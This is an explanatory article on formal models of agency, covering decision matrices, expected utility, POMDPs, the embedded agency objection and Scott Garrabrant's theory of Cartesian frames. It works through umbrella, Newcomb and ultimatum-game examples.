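# Formal models of agency: representing an agent's options, beliefs and goals

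## Agent, environment and the three things to represent

A formal model of agency is a mathematical description of something that acts, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. A full model represents three things: what the agent can do, what it believes, and what it is trying to bring about. Philosophers and economists developed the best-known models in the twentieth century, mostly to work out how a rational agent should choose. Some researchers now also start from a system's observed behaviour and ask which beliefs and goals fit it.

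A person about to set off on a long walk has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her options are to take it or leave it at home. She believes that rain is somewhat more likely than not. She wants to stay dry, but she would rather not carry an umbrella on a dry day. A new forecast could change her belief without changing what she wants, and losing the umbrella would reduce her options without changing her belief or her wants.

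### The decision matrix

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses this case to introduce the decision matrix. Each row is an act, and each column is a state, meaning something outside the person's control that affects the result. Each cell holds the outcome of one act in one state, here with a number for how much she values it.

| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
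|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (5) | dry but encumbered (5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (0) | dry and free (10) |

Using this table means assuming that in every possible world (one complete way things could go), the person performs exactly one act and exactly one state holds. It also means assuming that any act can be performed in any state, and that the act and state together determine the outcome. A Cartesian frame keeps this structure, with a possible world in each cell, but leaves out the probabilities and values.

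Decision theorists usually read the probabilities as degrees of belief, so that 0.6 measures how confident the person is of rain. They could also read them as objective chances, or as the confidence that her evidence warrants, and the arithmetic would stay the same. The values come from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. The expected utility of an act A is the average of these numbers, weighted by probability:

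EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o,

where P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An agent who maximises expected utility therefore takes it.

The utilities have to express more than a ranking. Suppose the person values being encumbered at 4, being wet at 2 and being free at 8. The order of the outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. The relative distances between utilities therefore affect which act is best. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying each by the same positive number, never changes which act is best.

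### The loop of observation and action

The matrix represents a single choice made without observing anything first. Suppose that the person can glance at the sky before she leaves, and that the sky is dark before 80 per cent of rainy walks and 30 per cent of dry ones. By Bayes's rule, a dark sky raises her probability of rain from 0.6 to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.12) = 0.8, and a clear sky lowers it to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.28) = 0.3. With the original utilities, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 under either sky, while leaving it has an expected utility of 2 under a dark sky and 7 under a clear one. She should therefore take it only if the sky is dark. This plan is itself an option. Since the probability of a dark sky is 0.6, the plan's expected utility is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8, which is higher than that of always taking the umbrella or always leaving it.

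A plan of this kind is called a policy. It is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from what it has observed so far. Policies matter most when the agent makes a series of choices. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the usual model of this situation, a loop in discrete time steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the environment's state and selects an action. One step later it receives a numerical reward, and the environment is in a new state. In a Markov decision process the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future.

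Agents rarely see the full state of their environment. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent acts over time on a hidden state that it sees only through noisy observations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses the POMDP to define beliefs and goals together. The agent's world-model gives the probability of each observation in each hidden state and the probability of each next state after each action. The agent's belief at any moment is a probability distribution over the hidden states. The agent updates this belief by using the world-model to predict how the state has changed, then applying Bayes's rule to the new observation.

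Suppose the person looks out at seven, sees a dark sky, and waits until eight to leave. The hidden state is whether rain is heading for her route, and at seven she assigns a probability of 0.8 that it is. In her world-model, approaching rain has a 75 per cent chance of still approaching an hour later, and if no rain is approaching, there is a 25 per cent chance that some will be an hour later. Her predicted belief for eight o'clock is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. At eight she looks again and sees that the sky has cleared. She uses Bayes's rule to lower her belief to about 0.35, and leaves the umbrella at home.

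The goal is represented by a utility function on trajectories, which are complete sequences of states, observations and actions. A policy and a world-model together give every trajectory a probability, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility. The world-model may not match the world. In Levine's example, a delivery drone has a harmless goal, but its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic.

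### What the standard model takes for granted

The modeller must draw the loop's boundary between agent and environment. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This usually puts the boundary inside the body, so that a robot's motors and a person's muscles count as environment. The computation of reward is also outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to rewrite it. The rule still allows many choices of boundary. In one of the chapter's exercises, a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and readers must decide whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

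Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nothing fixes the boundary between an agent and its environment. They borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on the activity. They also cite earlier work by Nan Jiang showing that even basic quantities such as the optimal policy can change with the boundary. They conclude more broadly that any judgement about whether a system is an agent depends on choices like where to draw this boundary. So far they support that conclusion only with a philosophical argument, and they leave a precise definition of a "frame" to future work, but the point about boundaries is hard to dispute.

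The channels across the boundary are also fixed. The agent receives observations and takes actions, and the environment affects it only through the observations. Rain that makes the person in the model wet, for example, cannot change how she reasons.

Finally, the modeller supplies the numbers that represent beliefs and goals, such as 0.6 and 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, concerned with how an agent's attitudes fit together and not with which desires are appropriate or which beliefs are reasonable. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the reward signal and can choose badly. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when that loses the game. Supplying these inputs is part of the job of designing or advising an agent, but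 someone trying to find out what an existing system believes and wants would be assuming the answer.

### The embedded agency objection

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that the loop requires an agent to stand outside its environment, which no real agent does. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is "playing real life". Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy is part of the environment she acts on and has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than the world she has to model, can reason about and modify herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

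AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical version of Alexei. It holds a probability distribution over all computable environments and picks actions with high expected reward under that distribution. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not exist in any of the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that an environment containing a second AIXI is also not among them. Both cases violate the usual assumption in Bayesian learning that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without this assumption, beliefs can oscillate forever and probabilities can stop corresponding to frequencies.

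Choice also becomes unclear. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five. On one standard reading, which Richard Jeffrey defended, P_A(o) is the probability of A and o together divided by the probability of A. If A is taking the ten, P_A(o) is undefined, because both probabilities are zero.

An agent that reasons by proof does no better. Suppose it searches for a proof of the sentence "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", and takes the five if it finds one. If a proof exists, the agent takes the five, which makes the first half of the sentence true. The second half is then also true, because its condition is false. So the sentence is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem, a logical system that can prove this about a sentence can prove the sentence itself.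 Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five instead of the ten.

One reply is that an agent should not assign probabilities to its own acts while deliberating. Leonard Savage's version of expected utility uses only the probabilities of the states and what each act would produce in each state. But this requires acts to be separated from states first, which causes trouble when the environment contains a predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time has put a million dollars in a closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An open box holds a thousand dollars. If utility is counted in dollars, taking only the closed box is worth 900,000 under Jeffrey's rule and taking both is worth 101,000. Under Savage's rule, taking both is always worth exactly 1,000 more than taking only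 the closed box. The two rules give the same answer in the umbrella example because carrying an umbrella is not evidence of rain.

The most direct repair of AIXI is to have it predict its own actions, observations and rewards with a single distribution, as products of the same world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved that for some sequence of actions this version never settles on correct predictions, even in an environment that shows the agent nothing and returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. The proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence itself. With a normalised form of the distribution, the agent does learn deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles more promising. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs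 which may themselves consult the oracle, and they randomise where a definite answer would create a paradox. They put agent and environment in the same class, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power.

The objection is therefore valid, but it matters more in some cases than in others. Modeling the walker as separate from the weather loses almost no accuracy, because the weather does not predict her or rewrite her preferences. Much more is lost when the agent is a program that shares a computer with copies of itself, or that can edit its own code.

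### Intentionality and the three stances

Beliefs and goals are about things, unlike most of what science describes. The person's belief is about the weather, and her goal is about a future in which she is dry. Philosophers call this property intentionality, a term they owe to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano. It is broader than the everyday sense of doing something on purpose. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, uses a linguistic test for it, by which a phrase is intentional if swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a true statement into a false one. The walker may believe that the forecaster on the radio expects rain without believing that the man upstairs does, if she doesn't know that they are the same person. A model built on possible worlds can capture this only if it includes worlds in which the two are different people.

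Dennett mainly asks when it makes sense to use such language at all. He imagines playing against a chess computer and distinguishes three ways to predict its next move. From the physical stance, one works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, one assumes that each part performs its function and works out what the program will do. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent, ascribes certain information and goals to it, and works out the best move given both. Formal versions of the intentional stance replace "the best move" with the policy that scores highest on a candidate goal.

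A prediction from the design stance fails if a fuse blows, and one from the intentional stance fails if the program is flawed, because it assumes that the design is good. Yet the intentional stance may be the only workable one for someone playing chess against the program. People also use it on animals without any theory. For example, anyone can predict that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese.

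In 1971, Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs. He saw adopting the stance as a practical decision, since the predictions are the same whatever one calls the things one ascribes. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* summarises his later position, which is a milder kind of realism. On this view, to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. The patterns that make the strategy work exist objectively, though only someone who adopts the stance will notice them. Whether matching structures exist inside the head is a separate question, which he regards as empirical and open. Even a thermostat barely qualifies as having beliefs. Its "belief" that the room is too cold has little content, because the same device connected to a water tank would regulate the water level.

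Dennett acknowledges that the method is circular. An observer infers beliefs from actions by assuming desires, and desires from actions by assuming beliefs. A neighbour who sees the walker take her umbrella can credit her with 0.6 confidence in rain and the first set of utilities, or with 0.7 confidence and the second set, since both fit what she did. To get around this, Dennett relies on what a creature needs for survival and assumes that natural selection has designed it well. This helps less with a machine that has no such history.

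Can one mathematical structure represent an agent's options, beliefs and goals together? And when an observer attributes a belief or goal to a system, what makes the attribution correct?

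## Cartesian frames: what an agent can do and what it can respond to

Of the three things a model of agency has to represent, options are the easiest to study alone. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) builds a theory of options on a structure that closely resembles the decision matrix. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Demski had already raised the embedded agency objection. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts on the theory, lists two problems with the usual models. They treat the agent and the environment as basic, connected by inputs and outputs in a simple and stable way, and they assume a particular way of dividing the world into variables. Garrabrant instead starts from options, environment states and the worlds that result, and tries to derive inputs, outputs and time from these.

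### The definition of a frame

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds is a triple (A, E, ·). A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of states the environment can be in, and · is a function that maps each option a in A and state e in E to a possible world a · e in W. If A and E are finite, the frame can be written as a matrix with a row for each option, a column for each environment state and a possible world in each cell.

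The umbrella decision from the previous section becomes this frame when the walker chooses without knowing the weather:

| | r (rain) | s (sun) |
|---|---|---|
| u (umbrella) | ur | us |
| n (no umbrella) | nr | ns |

Here ur is the world in which she has an umbrella and it rains, and the other labels work the same way.

Mathematicians already knew these objects as Chu spaces. Garrabrant renamed them because he interprets them as descriptions of agency. "Cartesian" refers both to the product A × E and to Descartes, who held that the soul is separate from the physical world. "Frame" indicates that the division into agent and environment is one of many ways of looking at W. The same possible worlds can have one frame in which the agent is a sports team and another in which it is a single player.

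Garrabrant describes the elements of A as ways the agent can choose to be, and avoids calling them actions or outputs, partly because it is often unclear what an agent's output is. When a person speaks, her output could be the movements of her mouth or the words. The same difficulty arises with Sutton and Barto's driver, whose actions could be muscle twitches or choices of destination. The question matters less in a frame, because the only thing that matters about an option is which world it leads to in each column.

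An option can also be a conditional plan, such as "take the umbrella only if it rains", or a long series of actions, such as "push the button every day for five years". Each of these is a single row. A column specifies what would happen under each of the agent's options, and this may include how other people would respond. Garrabrant suggests reading the set of columns as the agent's uncertainty about which game it is playing.

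### What the agent can make true

A property of the world is a subset S of W, made up of the worlds that have the property. "It rains", for example, is the set {ur, nr}. Garrabrant defines three relations between an agent and a property:

- S is ensurable if there is an option a such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- S is preventable if there is an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e in E.
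- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

S is ensurable if at least one row of the matrix lies entirely inside S, and preventable if at least one row lies entirely outside it. Preventing S is therefore the same as ensuring its complement.

In the blind umbrella frame, the walker can ensure {ur, us} by taking the umbrella and {nr, ns} by leaving it. She can also ensure any larger set that contains one of these, since guaranteeing a property guarantees everything that follows from it. That makes seven ensurable properties: the two pairs, all four sets of three worlds, and W itself. Only two of them are controllable:

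- {ur, us}, having an umbrella
- {nr, ns}, not having one

The agent stays dry in every world except nr, so the property of staying dry is {ur, us, ns}. She can ensure it by taking the umbrella, but she cannot prevent it, because she has no way to get wet if the sun shines. Staying dry is therefore ensurable but not controllable, even though it is what she cares about.

These definitions fit an older idea in decision theory. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), which presents part of the theory to philosophers, quotes Richard Jeffrey's definition of an act as a proposition that the agent has the power to make true if he pleases. On this view, "I stay dry" can be an act just as much as "I pick up the umbrella". Unlike the usual models, a frame does not separate an agent's immediate motor outputs from their later effects.

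Ensurability is a worst-case notion, because an option has to work in every column, however unlikely. Giving the agent more rows or removing columns can therefore only add to what it can ensure, prevent and control.

### What the agent can respond to

The usual models have inputs, such as the observation an agent receives at each step of a POMDP. A Cartesian frame has no inputs, so Garrabrant defines an agent as able to observe a property if it can make any of its choices depend on that property.

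To state this exactly, take two options a₀ and a₁ and a property S. An option a implements the conditional policy "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁" if it meets two conditions for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e

S is observable if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁ in A, the agent also has an option in A that gives the same result as a₀ when S holds and the same result as a₁ when it doesn't. Observability is therefore a property of the whole set of options and doesn't require a separate act of observation.

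In the blind frame the walker cannot observe rain. The policy "if it rains, take the umbrella, otherwise leave it" would need a row reading ur, ns, which the matrix doesn't have. The same kind of check rules out every other nontrivial property, so her only observables are the empty set {}, which is never true, and W, which is always true.

Now let her see the weather before she chooses. She gains two options, taking the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r) and taking it exactly when the sun shines (u↔s):

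| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

The controllable properties are now:

- {ur, us}, having an umbrella
- {nr, ns}, not having one
- {ur, ns}, having an umbrella exactly when it rains
- {nr, us}, having an umbrella exactly when the sun shines

The observable properties are:

- {} and W, the trivial ones
- {ur, nr}, rain
- {us, ns}, sun

Rain passes the test because taking the first cell from any row and the second cell from any other gives a row that is already in the matrix.

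The matrix does not determine which of the walker's four options are basic and which are policies built from them. One can start with u and n and build the other two from them, but Garrabrant points out that one could equally start with "match the rain" and "match the sun". Always carrying the umbrella would then be the conditional policy of matching the rain if it rains and matching the sun if it is sunny.

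### How strict the definition is

An event is observable only if every policy that conditions on it is available to the agent. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his *Alignment Newsletter*, calls the criterion black-or-white for this reason. Suppose the walker can see the weather but has no option of carrying an umbrella only in sunshine, perhaps because she could never bring herself to do it. Deleting that option, the bottom row of the matrix, removes rain from her observables, even though she still has the sensible option of carrying an umbrella only in rain.

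Imperfect evidence does not count as observation either. In the previous section, the walker glanced at the sky, a rough guide to the weather. To represent this in a frame, let the possible worlds record the sky as well as the rain and the umbrella. The frame has four columns, one for each combination of rain or sun with a dark or clear sky. The walker has four options: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only under a dark sky, or take it only under a clear one. She can observe whether the sky is dark but not whether it rains, since none of her options is to take the umbrella exactly when it rains. The matrix would be the same if dark skies had nothing to do with rain. Representing the sky as evidence would require probabilities on the columns, which the theory does not yet include.

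If an agent in a Cartesian frame can observe two properties, it can also observe their opposites and any combination of them with "and" or "or", because it can nest one conditional policy inside another. Its observations therefore include everything that follows logically from them. Most models distinguish what an agent senses from what it could infer, but a Cartesian frame treats both as observed.

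### Adding a meteor

Garrabrant's third example adds a column m, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born. There is then no question of an umbrella, so every option leads to the same world, also labelled m:

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u↔r | ur | ns | m |
| u↔s | nr | us | m |

This agent has no controllables, which are properties it can both ensure and prevent. Every row contains m, so a property must include m for the agent to ensure it and exclude m for the agent to prevent it.

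Its observables are:

- {} and W
- {ur, nr}, rain
- {us, ns}, sun
- {m}, the meteor
- {ur, nr, us, ns}, no meteor
- {ur, nr, m}, rain or the meteor
- {us, ns, m}, sun or the meteor

The entry {m} is odd because the agent counts as observing the meteor even though the agent never exists in the world where the meteor strikes. The policy "if the meteor strikes then a₀, otherwise a₁" has to match a₀ only in the third column, where all options are the same, so option a₁ already implements it.

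The empty list of controllables is a more serious problem, since almost any realistic model of a person would include a column in which she dies too early to act. One remedy is to look at ensurables instead. The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella", and three other pairs in the same way. The other remedy is to assume that the meteor does not strike, which deletes its column and restores the four-row matrix. Garrabrant still uses controllables as his main counterpart of outputs because they have other convenient features. That is reasonable for the mathematics, but anyone using a frame to describe a real agent should also report the ensurables or state which columns they have excluded.

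### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

In all three frames the two lists have no property in common. Garrabrant proves that this always holds, using a lemma about columns.

**Lemma.** If S is observable, every column of the matrix lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it.

Suppose S is observable but some column e is mixed. Then a₀ · e is outside S for some option a₀, and a₁ · e is inside S for some option a₁. Because S is observable, the agent also has an option a that implements "if S then a₀, otherwise a₁". In column e, this option produces the world a · e.

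- If a · e is in S, then a has to match a₀ there. But a₀ · e is outside S.
- If a · e is outside S, then a has to match a₁ there. But a₁ · e is inside S.

Both cases are contradictory, so there is no mixed column.

**Theorem.** If E is not empty, no property is both observable and controllable.

If S is controllable, one row lies entirely inside S and another lies entirely outside it. Any column crosses both rows, so it is mixed, and S is not observable by the lemma. The theorem needs at least one column because, in a matrix with no columns, every property would trivially be ensurable, preventable and observable.

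If the walker could observe whether she has the umbrella, she would need the option "leave it if I have it, and take it if I don't". Nobody could carry out that plan, just as nobody can assign a truth value to "this sentence is false". No possible row could represent the plan, so adding rows to the frame would not help.

A slightly stronger result is that if S is both observable and ensurable, it is inevitable. Since S is ensurable, some row lies entirely inside S, so every column has at least one cell in S. By the lemma, every column therefore lies entirely inside S. The agent ensures S only in the sense that no outcome outside S was possible.

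The converse of the lemma is false. In the blind frame, the first column contains only rainy worlds and the second only sunny ones, yet the walker cannot observe rain. A property is observable only if the environment alone determines it and the agent has all the conditional options.

The agent in the previous section knew its own program and became certain it would take the five-dollar bill. In a frame with both bills among its options, which bill it takes is controllable, so the agent cannot observe it in advance. This keeps the knowledge that caused the problem out of the agent's inputs, but the theory does not tell an agent what to do if it finds a proof about its own behaviour. Garrabrant discusses such a case in the comments on *Time in Cartesian Frames* (2020), the last post of the sequence. An agent receives a proof that it will take a certain action and then has to choose, and its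 choice helps determine whether it receives the proof at all. He thinks the full proof cannot be a true input for the agent. He also regards combining frames with uncertainty about logical facts as a major open problem, because a frame starts from possible worlds that never come about, and it is hard to define a world in which a provable statement is false.

### The bystander and the all-powerful agent

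Two more frames on the same four worlds show how the definitions apply in extreme cases. The first describes a powerless bystander. It has one row and four columns, with cells ur, nr, us and ns, so the environment determines both the weather and the umbrella. The bystander controls nothing, yet all 16 subsets of W are observable for him. He has only one option, so a₀ and a₁ are always the same, and that option implements every conditional policy.

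The second frame has four rows and one column, so its agent decides everything, including the weather. The agent controls all 14 properties other than {} and W, and observes only those two.

These results seem backwards, since one would expect an agent that can do anything to be able to find out anything, and there seems to be no reason why a powerless bystander should see everything. Garrabrant replies that the theory is about choices, so the nearest thing it has to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. The all-powerful agent has nothing to condition on, because it could falsify whatever it was trying to observe.

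The reply is consistent, but it shows how far the technical sense of "observe" is from the ordinary one. A bystander watching closely and one fast asleep have the same frame, so both "observe" everything. Changing the number of options can also change what an agent observes, even when its senses stay the same. If someone straps the umbrella to the walker's arm, the blind matrix loses its second row, and she counts as observing the rain even with her eyes shut. If she gets the strap off, she has two options again and no longer observes it.

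What a machine observes likewise depends on what the modeller counts as its options. Shah compares observables to the inputs of a neural network. If the network is modelled as choosing its parameters, and so what to compute, its outputs can depend on its inputs in any way, so it observes those inputs. But on this reading a network with fixed parameters has only one row, like the bystander, and trivially observes everything.

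"Observable" is therefore best read as "available as a condition for choice". An agent with several options that matter does need access to a property to observe it. But observing a property in this sense is different from having a belief about it, because a belief can be false and can be held with more or less confidence, while the agent's choices track an observable property without error.

### Deriving time

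By the theorem, an agent cannot control what it observes, which suggests that the facts it observes come before the facts it controls. For example, whether it rains is settled before the walker picks up her umbrella. The definition of a frame doesn't mention time, so Garrabrant asks how much information about time he can recover from the matrix.

He compares this to a problem in game theory. The extensive form of a game is a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at each move. The normal form is a table of complete strategies, which no longer shows the order of moves explicitly. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player offers a split of some money and the other accepts or rejects it. If there are two possible offers, A and B, the second player has four strategies: accept both, reject both, accept only A, or accept only B. If the worlds record both the offer and the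 reply, the second player's frame has the same shape as that of the walker who sees the weather, and the offer is observable.

This works for an agent that makes one decision after seeing everything relevant, but it is too crude for an agent that acts several times. For example, if the options are plans for a whole year, the agent can observe only what it can already condition on when the year starts, because its January choices cannot depend on what happens in June.

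*Time in Cartesian Frames* uses a small example. Yosef and Zoe choose a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four strategies: pick 0, pick 1, copy Yosef's first digit or flip it. Yosef has eight, because he picks a first digit and then has four ways of responding to Zoe. This is his frame:

| | Zoe: 0 | Zoe: 1 | Zoe: copy | Zoe: flip |
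|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then flip | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then flip | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

Yosef cannot observe the second digit in this frame. In the "copy" column, the second digit is 0 in the top four rows and 1 in the bottom four, so the column is mixed and the lemma rules out observing that digit. Yet he can respond to the second digit when he chooses the third.

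Garrabrant handles this by externalising the first digit, which means moving that choice from the agent to the environment. Yosef's options fall into two groups of four, according to their first digit. Each new column combines one group with one of Zoe's strategies. Each new option selects one member from each group, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 options. The new matrix has eight columns, in identical pairs. When the first digit is 0, for example, Zoe picks 0 whether her strategy is to always pick 0 or to copy Yosef. Merging the duplicates leaves four columns, one for each combination of the first two digits.

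The 16 options are all the ways of making the third digit depend on the first two. In the new frame, the first two digits are both observable, and Yosef can no longer control the first. He has more options after losing that control because each option now has to specify what he would do if the first digit were 0 and if it were 1. In the old frame, a plan that began with 0 did not need to cover the case where the first digit was 1.

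Garrabrant generalises this by representing a time as a partition T of the possible worlds, which groups two worlds together if their histories agree up to that time. Later times give finer partitions, because histories that agreed up to noon may differ by one o'clock. A property is observable after time T if it is observable in the frame that results from externalising T. This frame represents the agent from that time onward, not the agent at that instant. The second digit therefore counts as observable as soon as Yosef has chosen the first, before Zoe has moved, because all of his remaining choices can depend on hers.

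Garrabrant proves that as the partitions get finer, the set of controllables never grows and the set of observables never shrinks. He describes the passage of time as a ritual in which an agent gives up control of the world in exchange for being able to condition on it. In Shah's chess example, by the time White makes her third move, she can no longer control her first two moves, but she can observe her opponent's first two. When Yosef's game is over and he has externalised everything, he has one option left. Every property is then observable and none is controllable, as with the powerless bystander.

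The modeller still chooses which partitions to treat as times, and the theorem holds for any sequence in which each partition refines the one before. It would hold equally if someone took the third digit to come first, so shrinking control and growing observation are not enough to identify the true order. The matrix does contain other evidence, since which properties become observable, and after which choices, can reveal something about who moved when. Externalising the third digit does not make the second observable, because Yosef still controls the first digit and Zoe may still copy it. The second digit becomes observable only when the first moves to the environment.

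Garrabrant thinks he has only begun to explore time, and he isn't certain that his definition is the best one. He suggests an alternative that would specify, for each set of facts, how finely some part of the agent could control the world while observing those facts. His next project was finite factored sets, which he discusses in the AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021). The project aims to model dependencies such as those between two chess players' moves and guesses without taking belief or agency as basic notions.

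### Choice as the starting point

Shah notes that the theory takes choice as fundamental. It models an agent as a set of options among which the agent can freely choose, without explaining where that freedom comes from, so one cannot apply a frame directly to deterministic physical laws, under which only one thing can happen. In Shah's view, a frame describes what agency looks like from the inside. Someone who already models part of the world as making choices can use a frame to understand that part's perspective. He warns readers not to expect a result that shows how to find agents in a neural network.

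He illustrates the point by treating the atmosphere as an agent. It either traps sunlight or does not, and the ice sheets either melt or do not. The world is hot if both happen, neutral if one happens, and cool if neither happens. Under the definitions, the atmosphere can ensure that the world is neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and can prevent a hot world by not trapping it, but there is no property that it controls. Describing the atmosphere this way is absurd, but the definitions still apply.

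Agent and environment have symmetric roles in the mathematics, so swapping the rows and columns of any frame gives another frame. In the swapped version of the blind umbrella matrix, the weather is the agent and controls whether it rains, while the walker is part of its environment. The modeller decides beforehand which side to call the agent.

The choice of frame can also settle questions that seem to belong to decision theory. Garrabrant and his co-authors give Newcomb's problem as an example of a decision matrix, with a column for each possible content of the closed box. The content is the same throughout each column, so the agent has no control over it in that frame. If the predictor is never wrong, one could instead use a frame with a single column, "the prediction matches the choice", in which taking one box leads to a million dollars and taking both leads to a thousand. In this frame,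 the agent controls the content of the box. The theory permits both frames and gives no reason to prefer either.

In *boundaries vs frames*, a later post, Garrabrant makes clear that he sees this as a central role of frames. He describes the main problem of decision theory as working out how to think of the world as a function of one's actions. Dividing the world into agent and environment does this, and so supplies all the facts about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. A frame is then a precise way to write down an answer to that problem, but whoever draws up the matrix must already have found the answer.

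The same post criticizes a simplification in the original definition. The function from A × E to W pairs every option with every environment state, as if the agent and the environment had nothing in common. Garrabrant calls this a thin frame and says the theory will have to move beyond it. In a thick frame, the agent and the environment share some features of the world, and they vary independently only once those features are held constant. He also says he now cares more about developing finite factored sets than Cartesian frames. He had hoped that they would reveal the one true way to divide the world into factors, but he now thinks it will not be that simple.

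## Levels of description and agents within agents

Each frame fixes the boundary between agent and environment and the level of detail, as do the models Garrabrant set out to improve. The theory gets its flexibility from rules for turning one frame into another. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says that frames make it more natural to describe the world at several levels and to treat agents as having smaller agents inside them.

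### When two frames describe the same situation

Suppose the walker who cannot see the weather can carry her umbrella in either hand, and the modeller distinguishes between rain from the west and rain from the south. The possible worlds don't specify which hand she uses or which direction the rain comes from.

| | rain from the west | rain from the south | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella in left hand | ur | ur | us |
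| umbrella in right hand | ur | ur | us |
| no umbrella | nr | nr | ns |

Two options are duplicates if they lead to the same world in every column, and two environment states are duplicates if they lead to the same world in every row. Merging all the duplicates gives what Garrabrant and his co-authors call the biextensional collapse of the frame. Here the result is the two-by-two matrix of the blind umbrella decision. Two frames are biextensionally equivalent if, after this merging, one can pair off their rows and their columns so that every cell matches. Merging Yosef's eight columns into four in the previous section was a step of this kind.

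*Biextensional Equivalence* aims to classify frames by how their agents and environments affect the possible worlds. Equivalent frames have the same ensurable, controllable and observable properties, because a second copy of a row gives the agent no new option. The number of rows is therefore a poor measure of an agent's power by itself, since an agent with a thousand identical rows is as powerless as the bystander with one.

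### Morphisms

A morphism relates two frames that need not be equivalent. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be frames over the same possible worlds. A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

The function g maps options forward, from C to D, and h maps environment states backward, from D to C.

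Garrabrant and his co-authors describe a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. The seaside road is slow in rain and has a view only in sun, while the highway is the same in any weather. The possible worlds here are numbers measuring how much she likes the result. She then discovers a country road that is always fast and pretty.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
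| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road (new) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Let C be the frame with the first two rows and D the frame with all three. Let g send each of the two old roads to itself, and let h send each kind of weather to itself. We must check six equations, one for each old road in each kind of weather. For the seaside road in rain, the equation is 1 = 1, because the road's value in rain is 1 in both C and D. The other two equations for the seaside road are 5 = 5 and 7 = 7, and all three for the highway are 5 = 5. So (g, h) is a morphism from C to D. There is no morphism from D to C, because it would have to send the country road to an option that yields 6, and C contains no 6.

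*Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* explains why the two functions go in opposite directions by treating a morphism as an interface that lets the agent of C play D's game. Suppose the agent picks a while D's environment is in state f. In C, the agent is playing a against h(f), and in D, it is playing g(a) against f. The equation guarantees that both descriptions lead to the same world.

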